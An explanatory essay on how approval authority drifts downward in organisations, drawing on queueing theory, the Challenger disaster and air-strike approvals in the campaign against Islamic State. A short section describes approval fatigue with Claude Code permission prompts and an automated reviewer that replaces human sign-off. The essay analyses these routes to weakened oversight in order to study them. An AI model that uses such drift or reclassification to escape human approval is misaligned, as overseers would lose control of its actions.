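# Why approval authority for consequential automated actions drifts downward over time

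## What does it mean for approval authority to drift downward?

In many organisations, a person who wants to take a dangerous or costly action needs someone else's approval first. A general approves an air strike that may kill bystanders, a finance director approves a large payment, and a programmer approves a command that an AI system proposes to run on a company's servers. Approval authority is the right to say yes or no before the action happens. It matters most for consequential actions, meaning those whose harm would be large or hard to undo, such as deleting a customer database that has no backup.

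Organisations usually assign approval of consequential automated actions to senior people who answer for the whole enterprise and are somewhat removed from the pressure to get the job done. Approval authority drifts downward when junior staff start giving these approvals, or when a standing rule or software replaces them, as often happens after a few years.

Drift can happen without anyone changing a rule. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole, separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. An organisation chart shows only formal authority. A minister who signs whatever her officials put in front of her keeps her formal authority, while the officials hold the real authority.

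### Five routes

In a hypothetical chemical plant, only the site director may approve switching off a safety alarm. That authority can shift away from the director in five ways.

1. The company changes the rule so that a lower rank may sign. After a winter of midnight phone calls, head office lets shift supervisors approve switch-offs.
2. The senior person signs without deciding. The director still signs every form, forty at a time on Friday afternoon, because the engineers have not been wrong yet.
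3. Staff reclassify the action, placing it in a category that needs a lower approval or none. Supervisors start to log switch-offs as "sensor maintenance", which never goes to the director.
4. One blanket approval replaces many. The director signs a single form covering every switch-off in the cleaning season.
5. A machine takes over the sign-off. Software compares each request with the plant's sensor readings and grants it if they look normal.

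Changing a rule or buying approval software leaves a record. Signing without deciding doesn't, because the right person's signature is still on the form. Reclassification is even harder to detect later, because the register shows the director approving every action logged as a switch-off and omits any logged as something else. The routes also reinforce one another. Once the director signs in batches of forty, a blanket form only formalizes existing practice, and software that at least checks the sensors may well be an improvement.

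### When delegation is not drift

Moving a decision down is not a fault in itself. One principle in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) is that control should sit "as low as is reasonably possible". The doctrine also defines target engagement authority, a commander's authority to approve a strike on a target. A commander who receives it may pass it further down only if the orders permit, and only after considering the kind of target, the level of risk, the weapons and the likely harm to civilians. The operation plan then lists who holds the authority.

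A deliberate delegation needs a reason, a record, and a review in which somebody with the power to take the authority back checks whether the reason still holds. At the chemical plant, head office could write down why shift supervisors may approve switch-offs, name the supervisors, and review their decisions after six months. If nobody reviews the delegation, a rule written for one bad winter becomes drift by the following summer, even though its wording is the same.

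A series of small delegations is harder to judge. The director passes the task of approval to a deputy, the deputy passes it to the supervisors, and the supervisors pass it to software. A memo gives a sensible reason for each step, but nobody considered whether software should replace the director. It seems right to count this as drift unless someone has reviewed the overall change from director to software.

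### Who approves an air strike

Armed forces have worked out in unusual detail how the rank needed to approve an action depends on its danger. Rules of engagement are the orders that state when, how and to what degree a force may use violence. They can also set how much expected harm to civilians each level of command may accept.

To apply such a limit, somebody has to predict the harm. This is called collateral damage estimation, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American procedure in five levels. At the first level, an analyst draws a hazard area around the target, wide enough for nearly any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. If no civilian object lies inside, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon shrink the area.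 By the fourth level, bombs generally have to explode inside the target building or below ground. If civilian objects still lie inside the area, the analyst estimates at the fifth level how many people the strike would kill or injure. Buildings with both military and civilian uses always go to the fifth level.

The casualty estimate is a multiplication:

floor area × fraction of the building affected × people per unit of area × casualty factor

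A table lists the density of people by type of building and time of day. The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25, depending on the building, the weapon and the fuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-storey apartment block measures 50 by 30 feet, so it has 3,000 square feet of floor. The analyst judges that half of it lies within range, the table lists 8 people per 1,000 square feet at night, and the factor is 1.0. The estimate is then 1,500 square feet times 8 people per 1,000 square feet times 1.0, or 12 casualties.

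Under the 2015 instruction, the commander then compared the estimate with a cut-off value in the rules of engagement. Above that value, the target had to go to the Secretary of Defense or the President for review, unless the rules had delegated the decision. If the cut-off in the example is 10, the strike needs that review. If someone raises the cut-off to 15, the commander in the field can approve the strike on the same estimate. If the cut-off stays at 10 but the analyst judges that a quarter of the block lies within range instead of half, the estimate falls to 6 and the commander can again approve it. The Joint Chiefs acknowledged that an analyst who models the surrounding buildings on the weakest one may reach a higher estimate than one who assumes stronger walls. They told analysts to be consistent and to brief the commander on their assumptions.

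The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value in 2018. A spokesman told the trade publication Defense Daily that the department had not found such values effective or useful. The estimation procedure is still in use, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cite a July 2024 edition in the syllabus for their analysts' course. The exact thresholds are classified, but *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (Waldman and Paradis, 2022) describes the general principle that more expected harm requires more precautions and eventually a higher-ranking approver.

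An approver of the right rank can still lack the facts. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul, Iraq, set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. Brigadier General John Richardson held target engagement authority that day. According to documents quoted by Defense Daily, the investigating officer concluded that Richardson did not know about the civilians and would have refused the strike if he had.

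Who must approve a strike depends on the time available as well as the expected harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into deliberate and dynamic, mainly by timing. Deliberate targeting covers planned targets, while dynamic targeting covers those that turn up during current operations, usually within the current 24 hours. Coordination and approval can be much shorter when the aircraft that finds a target can also hit it. Strikes in self-defence fall outside the targeting manual's procedures, and units below the levels of command that would normally have to agree can call them in. Waldman and Paradis argue that US forces fighting Islamic State invoked self-defence where the threat was less clear. If so, those strikes were a real case of reclassification.

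### Signing limits and permission prompts

Companies do something similar with money, using a schedule of signing limits, a table showing how much each rank may commit on the company's behalf. A firm might let a team leader sign for up to $5,000, a department head for up to $100,000 and the finance director for up to $1 million, with anything larger going to the board. The schedule has the same two weak points as the casualty cut-off. The firm can raise the limits, or a team leader can split a $9,000 order into two of $4,500.

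With AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or making payments, there may be no ranks for authority to move down through. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, long asked its users by default for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, answering many of these permission prompts leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Since the user may be the only approver, authority then drifts from that person to a standing rule or to a machine.

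Claude Code offers both. Some prompts include a "don't ask again" option, a small blanket approval, which Anthropic restricts to prompts that can show the user everything the option would allow. Users can also choose a permission mode, and Anthropic publishes a table of what the agent may do without a prompt in each mode. In March 2026 the company added a mode in which Claude itself makes permission decisions on the user's behalf, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In this mode Claude acts as an automated reviewer, which is software that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person.

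### How to measure drift

Covering all five routes requires several measurements: the rank of the signer, the share of actions that reach that rank, the time spent per decision, the rejection rate, and the share of seeded bad cases that the approver catches. A seeded case is a known bad request that a tester places among the real ones.

| Route | What changes | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|
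| Rule change | The rank of the signer falls | Time per decision; rejection rate |
| Signing without deciding | Time per decision and seeded cases caught both fall | Rank of the signer; share of actions reaching that rank |
| Reclassification | The share of actions reaching the senior rank falls | Rank of the signer on whatever still arrives |
| Blanket approval | The share of actions that get a decision of their own falls | Rank of the signer on the blanket form |
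| Machine sign-off | The share of actions reaching any person falls | Rejection rate, if the software refuses as often as the person did |

The share of actions that reach a given rank depends heavily on which actions are included in the total. The chemical plant has to count every time an alarm was taken offline, whatever the log calls it. If it counts only the entries marked "switch-off", the director's share will always be 100%. Short decision times alone don't prove neglect, because an expert may need only fifteen seconds for an easy form, but four seconds is too short for anyone to read a two-page form.

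People quote approval and rejection rates more than they should. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 990 should be approved and 10 should be rejected. A perfect approver approves 99% of them. An approver who says yes to everything without reading it approves 100%. An approver who reads nothing but rejects ten at random to appear careful also approves 99%, but on average lets through 99 of every 100 bad requests.

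In general, let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *c* the share of bad requests that the approver catches, and *f* the share of sound requests that the approver wrongly refuses. Then:

approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

With *b* at 1% and no wrongful refusals, a perfect approver approves 99% of requests, and one who catches nothing approves 100%. Changes in the requests can easily outweigh that one-point difference. If the people asking become more careful and *b* halves, the perfect approver's rate rises to 99.5%, which is the rate an approver who misses half of the bad requests would have had before the improvement.

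A high approval rate does not by itself show that real authority has moved down. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that when he asked General Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, for authority to exceed a casualty cut-off, Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". Gersten took this as an instruction to use his own judgement, and on that reading real authority had already moved down to him. But an officer who must wake a four-star general in the middle of the night may bring him only strong cases, so the requirement may have been useful even though Austin never refused. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this rate is also ambiguous because, as Anthropic says, most of those prompts are probably for safe and routine commands.

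Seeded tests avoid this problem because the tester knows which requests are bad, and so can measure *c* directly. But the planted cases have to resemble the bad requests that really occur, and an approver who knows a test is under way will read more closely than usual. Small tests can also overstate *c*, since an approver who catches only 74% of bad requests will still catch ten out of ten about one time in twenty. For air strikes, the test has to take place in an exercise, where nobody can bomb a planted target by mistake. The same test works on software, so the chemical plant could give identical bad requests to its director, its supervisors and its automated reviewer, and compare how many each one stops.

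## Why do speed and volume push approvals down?

An approver who reads every request can deal with only so many an hour, and waits become long well before requests reach that limit. Suppose the director of the chemical plant needs ten minutes on average to decide a request, which gives a capacity of six an hour. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for a single approver. It assumes that requests arrive at random, independently of one another, and that most decisions are short while a few take very long (an exponential distribution):

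mean time from request to answer = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrival rate)

At three requests an hour, an answer takes 20 minutes on average. At 5.4 an hour it takes 100 minutes, and at 5.9 it takes ten hours, with an average of 59 requests on the director's desk. The workload rises by only 9% between 5.4 and 5.9 requests an hour, but the wait becomes six times as long. The director can't save idle time on Monday for Tuesday's rush, so a nearly full schedule leaves almost no time to clear a backlog.

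The ten-hour wait is a long-run average. A queue that starts empty would need many weeks of round-the-clock work to reach it, and an office that clears its queue every evening never will. As spare capacity disappears, real waits still climb in the same way.

An approver with time to spare can still miss short deadlines. Under the same assumptions, the share of requests still unanswered after *t* hours is e^(−(capacity − arrival rate) × *t*). At three requests an hour, the director is idle half the time, but 22% of answers would miss a 30-minute deadline and 78% would miss a five-minute one.

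### Four ways to shorten the queue

Starting from 5.9 requests an hour and a ten-hour wait, the plant can do four things.

| Way out | Example | New mean time | Route down that it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| More approvers | A second, equally fast approver shares the queue | 13 minutes | Rule change, or machine sign-off if the second approver is software |
| Less time per case | The director spends nine minutes instead of ten | 78 minutes | Signing without deciding |
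| Fewer cases sent up | One request in ten no longer goes to the director | 87 minutes | Reclassification or blanket approval |
| Fewer actions | The plant switches off alarms 10% less often | 87 minutes | None |

A second director would keep approval at the same level, but a plant has only one, so the extra approver is usually a deputy, a supervisor or a program. It is even easier for the director to read a little faster. Cutting each review from ten minutes to nine removes almost nine hours of waiting, and a nine-minute review wouldn't seem careless. But if requests then grow by 12%, to 6.6 an hour, the wait rises to 15 hours and the director has to cut another minute from each review.

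Sending one request in ten elsewhere shortens the queue as much as avoiding those requests by switching off fewer alarms. It is also much easier for the people making the requests, who can keep working as before. Switching off fewer alarms is the only option that leaves authority where it was, but it reduces production.

The arithmetic shows that at least one of the four has to change once there are more requests than the approver can handle. Which one changes depends on what people know and what they stand to gain.

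### What an overloaded superior still controls

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects are worth doing. The superior learns this with probability *E* and picks the project she prefers. The subordinate learns it with probability *e*. If only he succeeds, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because she knows too little to choose a better one. If neither succeeds, no project goes ahead.

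Suppose, with invented numbers, that *E* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.5. In practice, the superior decides 80% of the time and the subordinate 10%. If the superior then takes on so many other duties that *E* falls to 0.2, the subordinate has more reason to prepare his proposals, because she is less likely to overrule him. If *e* rises to 0.7 as a result, she decides 20% of the time and he decides 56%, although her formal authority hasn't changed.

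As the person proposing an action learns more about it, the approver gains less by checking. The approver then checks less, which makes the proposer's preparation more worthwhile, so the two changes reinforce each other.

Urgency has a similar effect. When delay reduces a project's value, the superior stops investigating sooner, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves it without investigating. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without formally modeling it, that a subordinate whose aims differ from hers might hold a proposal back until little time remains. A superior who suspects this should look most closely at requests that arrive just before a deadline.

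Aghion and Tirole also conclude that some overload is good for a firm, because a boss with too many subordinates has to leave them alone, and they show more initiative as a result. How far this applies to dangerous actions is doubtful. The benefit comes from subordinates searching for good projects that nobody has thought of yet. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, and closer checking improves behavior. Approving a request to switch off an alarm looks more like monitoring, although a supervisor may need some initiative to find a safer way to do the repair.

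The model explains unread approvals less well when a rare request can be disastrous. In the model, the superior signs proposals unread because the subordinate's favourite project is, on average, worth something to her. But suppose that 99 of every 100 requests save the plant $1,000 each and the other costs it $1 million. Signing all of them unread gains $99,000 and loses $1 million, so a director with no time to read should refuse everything. A director who signs anyway either won't bear the loss or believes that bad requests are much rarer than they are.

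### Passing up only the exceptions

A plant can also reserve the director's attention for the cases that need it. In economist Luis Garicano's 2000 theory, workers solve common problems themselves and refer upward only those they can't solve, which saves the time of the few people with rare knowledge. If supervisors settle 80% of the plant's 5.9 requests an hour, the director receives about 1.2. Even if these harder cases take 20 minutes each, the director answers in 33 minutes on average instead of ten hours.

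On this view, authority moves down because the knowledge is already at the lower level, or because training has put it there, and the move is beneficial. Evidence for the theory comes from law firms, where junior lawyers do the routine work and partners handle the hard cases. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard used the earnings and organisation of American lawyers to estimate that working in hierarchies raises the industry's output by at least 30%. *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*, which uses 1992 census data on thousands of law offices, also reports evidence consistent with this kind of model.

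Output is an incomplete measure for approvals, though. Garicano's hierarchy sorts problems by how hard they are to solve, while approval rules are supposed to sort actions by how much harm they could do. A request to switch off a gas alarm for an hour may be easy to understand, but granting it could kill somebody. The hierarchy also relies on the junior person to recognise an exception.

### When the exception stops looking exceptional

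NASA had a formal procedure for passing exceptions up to senior managers. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in its space shuttle's boosters to keep hot gas inside. In January 1986 a joint failed and the shuttle Challenger broke up, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident described four levels of approval before each launch. Contractors certified their parts in writing. Project managers at NASA's centres then reviewed them, followed by the shuttle programme manager in Houston and finally a meeting chaired by a senior headquarters official.

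After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had eroded one O-ring by 0.171 inches. The earlier analysis had predicted a maximum of 0.090. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, imposed a "launch constraint", which required someone to resolve the problem or justify flying with it before each launch. The Presidential Commission found that NASA's rules sent such constraints to the programme manager in Houston. Mulloy waived this one for six flights in a row, and neither the programme manager nor the headquarters official knew about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-ring concerns in general and that the review records would show it. But the Commission concluded that nobody had conveyed the seriousness of those concerns to headquarters in the reviews, and it found no mention of the constraint in any review briefing.

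An unresolved problem also created work because it came up at every flight review. In December 1985 the contractor, Thiokol, asked NASA to close the O-ring problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. One of them, Brian Russell, explained that the engineering director at NASA's Marshall centre wanted to clear the list of problems that had been open for six months or more. Five days before the launch, an entry in the tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry a mistake, but it had the effect of a reclassification because the final reviews no longer listed the O-rings as an open problem.

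Reports also got shorter as they moved up to senior officials. In February 1985, an 18-page briefing on O-ring damage included a warning that cold weather made leaks more likely. By the time it reached the headquarters review, it was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. Senior officials who review a whole spacecraft can't read 18 pages on every part, so someone below them has to decide which facts they see.

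The Commission concluded that the officials who approved the launch would very probably have refused if they had known all the facts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues instead, in *System Effects*, that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage and its history, and had come to regard it as an acceptable risk. This is the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from expected performance as normal. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits Vaughan's 1996 book about the launch decision with popularising the idea.

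Vaughan describes how people at NASA came to take the warnings less seriously. Flights with little or no damage often followed flights with damage, so the engineers believed their latest fix had worked. When something unprecedented happened, they thought it unlikely to happen again. When damage kept recurring, they came to see it as normal for the machine. Senior officials depended on the project engineers for information and analysis, so each review confirmed the engineers' judgement. NASA did ground the shuttle for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct. Schedule pressure mattered most when the danger was ambiguous.

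Better reporting would have helped if the senior officials lacked facts, but it would have changed little if they had the facts and shared the engineers' view of them. The Commission's evidence supports each explanation in part. Headquarters officials never heard about the waivers, but in August 1985 they received a briefing that listed every earlier case of O-ring damage. The Commission judged that briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight, but the flights continued.

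Most of the engineers and managers Vaughan studied believed they were following the rules. Snook studied a case in which people had moved away from them, the 1994 shootdown of two American helicopters by two American fighter aircraft over northern Iraq. His book *Friendly Fire* explains the shootdown partly by "practical drift", the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". According to the Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift*, this happens because the rules apply everywhere and stay the same while the work varies from place to place, so people find workarounds that suit their own task.

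A workaround can be harmless until it affects a group that doesn't know about it. At the chemical plant, the night shift might start switching off alarms after a phone call to the control room, because the director is asleep. A visiting maintenance crew still assumes that every alarm is on unless it has seen the director's signature. Both groups act sensibly given what they believe about each other, but the crew may start welding beside a gas detector that is off.

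In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey take a different approach to the same shootdown, treating an accident as a failure to keep adequate control over safety at each level of the organisation. For the plant, that means asking both how the phone calls began and why nobody above the night shift noticed them.

### Why loosening is easier than tightening

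The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explains in general terms where such habits lead in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). People have some freedom in how they do a job, within three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier methods, which moves it away from an unbearable workload. Both pressures push work towards the safety boundary. This drift happens without anyone planning it, because people vary their methods a little every day and keep what saves time or money.

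Hazardous workplaces usually have several defences against the same accident, and approval is one of them. Rasmussen notes that breaching one defence has no visible effect, because the others still work. How much one person can safely skip depends on what other people have already skipped, which that person usually can't see. In Rasmussen's analysis of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, people responsible for cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking had each tried to save time or money in their own department, and none of them could see the combined effect.

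The ratchet argument, as it might be called, is that an organisation keeps collecting evidence against an approval and hardly any in its favour. Everyone who waits for the approval notices the delay, every day. The accidents it prevents are rare, and when it does prevent one, nobody sees anything happen.

Suppose the plant's staff make 20 switch-off requests a week, and each waits an hour for the director's approval. One request in 2,000 would cause a serious accident, but the director would catch it. If the plant drops the approval step for six months, it saves 520 hours of waiting over 520 requests. There is a 77% chance that no accident happens and the trial looks like a success. If it does, the relaxed rule becomes normal, and the next proposal to relax it starts from there. Anyone who wants the old rule back has to ask for an hour's delay on every request to prevent an accident that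 has not happened.

The trial may still have been a good idea. On these numbers, the director's approval adds 2,000 hours of waiting for each accident it prevents. That is probably too much waiting to prevent a spilled tank of cleaning fluid, but very little to prevent an explosion. The trial can't show which kind of accident the approval would prevent, because six months without an accident is likely in either case.

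Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without such a loss. Even if each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which each survival seems to justify another turn.

A visible accident can move approval authority back up. After Challenger, NASA opened all levels of its launch review to engineers and moved control of the shuttle programme to headquarters. But Vaughan reports that some of the improvements did not last. By 2003, when falling foam led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA had accepted foam damage much as it had once accepted O-ring damage. Vaughan doesn't attribute this to forgetfulness alone, because budget decisions by the White House and Congress had also undermined the reforms.

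Rasmussen, Vaughan and Snook all started from disasters and traced the causes back. Their cases show that drift can end in an accident and suggest how, but they can't show how often it does, because there are no public inquiries into plants where approvals slipped without an accident.

### How to tell the explanations apart

All of these explanations predict that approvals move down under pressure, so another example of this can't show which explanation is better. They differ on when approvals should move down and what else should change when they do.

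| Explanation | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing | Authority moves down as requests approach capacity or deadlines shorten, and can return when the pressure eases | Approvals move down just as fast where approvers have time to spare |
| Aghion and Tirole | Superiors with more subordinates or less time overrule fewer requests of the same quality | Busy superiors catch as many seeded bad cases as idle ones |
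| Garicano | Authority goes to the lowest rank that can solve the problem, and moves up again when asking a superior becomes cheaper | Juniors keep the authority although they catch fewer seeded bad cases |
| Vaughan | Limits loosen after anomalies that did no harm, and approvers sincerely believe the risk is low | Approvers privately think the risk is high and sign anyway |
| Snook | Practice departs from procedure wherever the procedure gets in the way of local work | Units keep to awkward procedures for years without supervision |
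| Rasmussen | Defences weaken fastest under strong pressure to cut costs or effort | Defences weaken just as fast where that pressure is absent |
| Ratchet | Rules loosen in small steps during quiet years and tighten suddenly after accidents | Organisations tighten rules in quiet years as often as they loosen them |

Aghion and Tirole warn against simply counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, because subordinates hold back requests they expect to be rejected. Seeded cases are a safer measure.

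Garicano's explanation is the hardest to separate from the others, because juniors in a busy workplace also get the most practice. A sudden surge in requests can help separate them. If the plant's requests double in a month, a shift of authority in that month is due to the load, because nobody's knowledge has changed much. Seeded cases can then test whether the supervisors catch as many bad requests as the director did. If they do, the shift did little harm, whatever caused it. Once the surge ends, the queue is no longer a reason to leave the director out. The ratchet argument looks weak if the director then gets the approvals back. But if the supervisors keep them despite catching fewer bad requests, neither the queue nor their knowledge can explain it.

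The subject of the knowledge also matters. A shift supervisor may know an alarm better than anyone else in the plant without knowing that a crew will be welding next door tomorrow. Aghion and Tirole expect firms to centralise decisions that affect other divisions, because a manager's own preferences are then most likely to hurt the rest of the firm. By that reasoning, approval of switch-offs that endanger a neighbouring unit should be among the last powers the director delegates, even if the supervisors are the experts on alarms.

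## How did approval of risky air strikes move down during the war against Islamic State?

In August 2014 the United States began leading an air campaign against Islamic State, the jihadist group that then ruled large parts of Iraq and Syria. At first, a four-star general in Florida had to approve nearly every strike that might hurt civilians. By early 2017, commanders much closer to the fighting could approve many of these strikes. Military spokesmen explained some of the changes publicly, so this campaign is easier to follow than most.

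### The limit of thirty

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to approve any strike expected to cause more than thirty civilian casualties, according to Human Rights Watch. In Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*, former Pentagon intelligence analyst Marc Garlasco recalls that 29 expected deaths were "not a problem" in a strike on Saddam Hussein, but that thirty meant asking Rumsfeld or President Bush. *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, puts the limit at 50, but it also says Rumsfeld approved over 50 strikes, so its writer may have confused the two figures. When Senator John Kerry asked in 2009 whether the rule still applied in Afghanistan, the Pentagon classified its answer.

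The rule was workable because few strikes reached the limit. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that planners took a list of 24 to 28 such targets to Bush, and that aircraft hit 20 of them. Months before the war, the staff had estimated the harm from striking planned targets.

Most of the harm seems to have come from unplanned strikes. American aircraft made 50 hurried attacks on Iraqi leaders and killed none of them. Human Rights Watch found that four of those attacks killed a total of 42 civilians. A Defense Department source said that Central Command had not made adequate estimates for all the leadership strikes because it thought it had no time. Without a proper estimate, commanders can't tell whether a strike exceeds the limit on expected casualties and should go to the defense secretary.

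### From Tampa to the front line

The war against Islamic State began under tighter control. Nearly all strikes that might put civilians at risk needed formal approval from Central Command's four-star commander in Tampa, Florida, according to Military Times. *Flawed Jointness in the War Against the So-Called Islamic State* (Lambeth, 2021) quotes Vice Admiral Mark Fox, then Central Command's deputy commander, who blamed the slow start partly on the White House's "extremely restrictive rules of engagement".

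Central Command began to delegate approval of risky air strikes in autumn 2015, after Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced a more aggressive strategy. Vanden Brook's *Pentagon acknowledges riskier airstrikes, more civilian casualties* explains that commanders wanted to hit targets that could disappear while they waited for approval, such as an Islamic State leader or a store of cash. Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the task force running the war, could now approve many of these strikes himself. His deputy could too, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*, and a spokesman said that lower-ranking officers could approve some. In the areas of heaviest fighting, a strike likely to kill or wound ten civilians could go ahead if the target was important enough. Central Command's headquarters in Tampa still decided on the riskiest strikes.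 The military did not acknowledge the change until April 2016.

The new rule may partly have formalized existing practice. General Austin never refused a request from Peter Gersten, who was a deputy commander of the task force when the delegation began.

Colonel Steve Warren, the task force's spokesman, described to Military Times how the delegation grew. When headquarters had seen the same type of target many times, it would tell the task force, "You don't need to show us that anymore." His example was oil trucks. This was in effect a blanket approval for a type of target, which saves time when the decisions are much alike. But an approver can't know from the type of target who is standing next to it. A run of approved strikes is also weak evidence of safety unless headquarters learns what happened on the ground. By then the Pentagon had acknowledged only 26 civilian casualties from more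 than 40,000 bombs.

Authority to approve strikes moved further down during the battle for Mosul, where Iraqi troops had stalled after two months of street fighting. On 26 December 2016 MacFarland's successor, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, issued a directive that sent coalition advisers closer to the front. The Associated Press article *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* describes one of them, Lieutenant Colonel James Browning, arranging fire for an Iraqi general by mobile phone. Browning said such requests used to go through "a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad". A spokesman confirmed that some troops could now call in strikes without going through a strike cell, an operations centre whose staff check the target and choose the weapon.

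Another spokesman, Colonel Joseph Scrocca, said a December change to the rules of engagement also let Townsend delegate approval of "certain strikes" to lower levels of command. The Cipher Brief notes that the military did not publicly define those strikes. Scrocca said a coalition officer and an Iraqi officer still had to approve each one. The lowest rank that could approve a strike is uncertain, because Browning's power to call one in doesn't prove that a lieutenant colonel could approve it alone. Some planned targets still went to a general for approval. In January 2017, staff took a suspected Islamic State headquarters to the commanding general of the coalition's land forces, according to CENTCOM's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report* (2022).

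### Did the standard change, or only the approver?

Officials insisted throughout that the delegations would not put more civilians at risk. In 2016 Warren said that the change "does not translate to more civilian casualties". The Washington Times (2017) reported that Townsend called the December changes "relatively minor adjustments" and denied that they had caused the deaths then in the news. The newspaper reported that General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, told Congress a day later that "we have not relaxed the rules of engagement", although he also described delegating the use of air power "down to the tactical edge".

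Votel's two statements are compatible if relaxing the rules means raising the amount of harm a commander may accept. But the approver's rank can matter even when the standard stays the same. The Pentagon's law of war manual, which The Cipher Brief quotes, gives two reasons for referring risky strikes to senior commanders. They are likely to understand the wider situation better, and they control more resources that could make the strike safer, such as extra drones. If rank made no difference, Central Command would have had little reason to require a four-star general's approval in the first place.

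The Cipher Brief still considers the change a rational trade of some of that knowledge for speed. Townsend could also take the authority back from a subordinate whose judgement he disliked, but this safeguard worked only if he found out about the bad decisions.

Commanders found it hard to get approvals from Tampa as quickly as they wanted. On 17 March 2017, coalition aircraft and artillery carried out 81 engagements in support of one Iraqi force in Mosul. An approver who spent ten minutes on each would have needed 13 and a half hours to consider them all. Under the 2003 rule, the president was expected to consider about two dozen targets in an entire invasion.

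### Calling it self-defence

Calling a strike self-defence let a unit avoid the usual approval without any new delegation of authority. The standing American rules allow a unit to defend itself or allied forces against an attack or "demonstrated hostile intent", meaning an imminent threat of attack. New York Times reporter Dave Philipps described the difference in Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*. Normally, a team had to watch a target for a set time to make sure no civilians were there. Then the commander with target engagement authority decided whether to strike, sometimes with a lawyer sitting beside them. In self-defence, the team could skip both steps.

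In 2021, Philipps and his colleagues reported on Talon Anvil, a secret strike cell of about 20 people, mostly from the Army's Delta Force. The cell launched perhaps 80% or 90% of the strikes in the war, although secrecy rules out an exact figure. People who had worked with the cell told the reporters that the commander with approval authority too often refused strikes or told the cell to wait. The cell then began to describe most of its strikes as self-defence, including some far behind the front. By late 2018, about 80% of the strikes called in by the task force that ran the cell were labelled self-defence, according to an Air Force officer cited in a Times article quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money.

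The people choosing the targets were usually senior sergeants on rotations of about three months. Colleagues told Philipps that bad strikes sometimes came in clusters when a new team arrived. Pilots refused to drop bombs when they thought the risk to civilians was too high, and intelligence analysts in the United States argued with the cell over a secure line. The pilots and analysts had no formal authority to approve a strike, but some of them checked more than the approval procedure required.

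Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who once directed such strikes, disputes this account in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He writes that sergeants never held final approval, because a senior officer either approved each strike or delegated the authority to a subordinate commander. He also argues that targets far from the front can still be threats, such as gun trucks driving towards allied troops from miles away or artillery within range. Ordinary approval could take hours or even weeks, which is too long for soldiers under attack. In Bryant's view, the rules provide for self-defence strikes and are not stretched to allow them.

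Bryant is right about distance, and the 80% figure rests on one officer's account. The share could also be high because the task force was supporting attacking troops and so would see many real threats to them. But a rule that depends on hostile intent gives the people who want a strike much of the say over whether the rule applies. In 2003 a casualty estimate determined whether a strike went to Rumsfeld. Under the self-defence rule, the cell decided whether a strike needed the usual approval by making its own judgement of the enemy's intentions.

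Refused requests could show whether the cell was reclassifying strikes to get around the commander. Suppose the commander tells the cell to wait before bombing a building, and an hour later the cell bombs it and calls the strike self-defence. That would be a way around the commander if nothing had happened at the building in the meantime, but not if gunmen had come out and started towards allied troops. Records of this kind exist, since CENTCOM investigators used chat logs and aerial video to reconstruct the January 2017 strike on the suspected headquarters.

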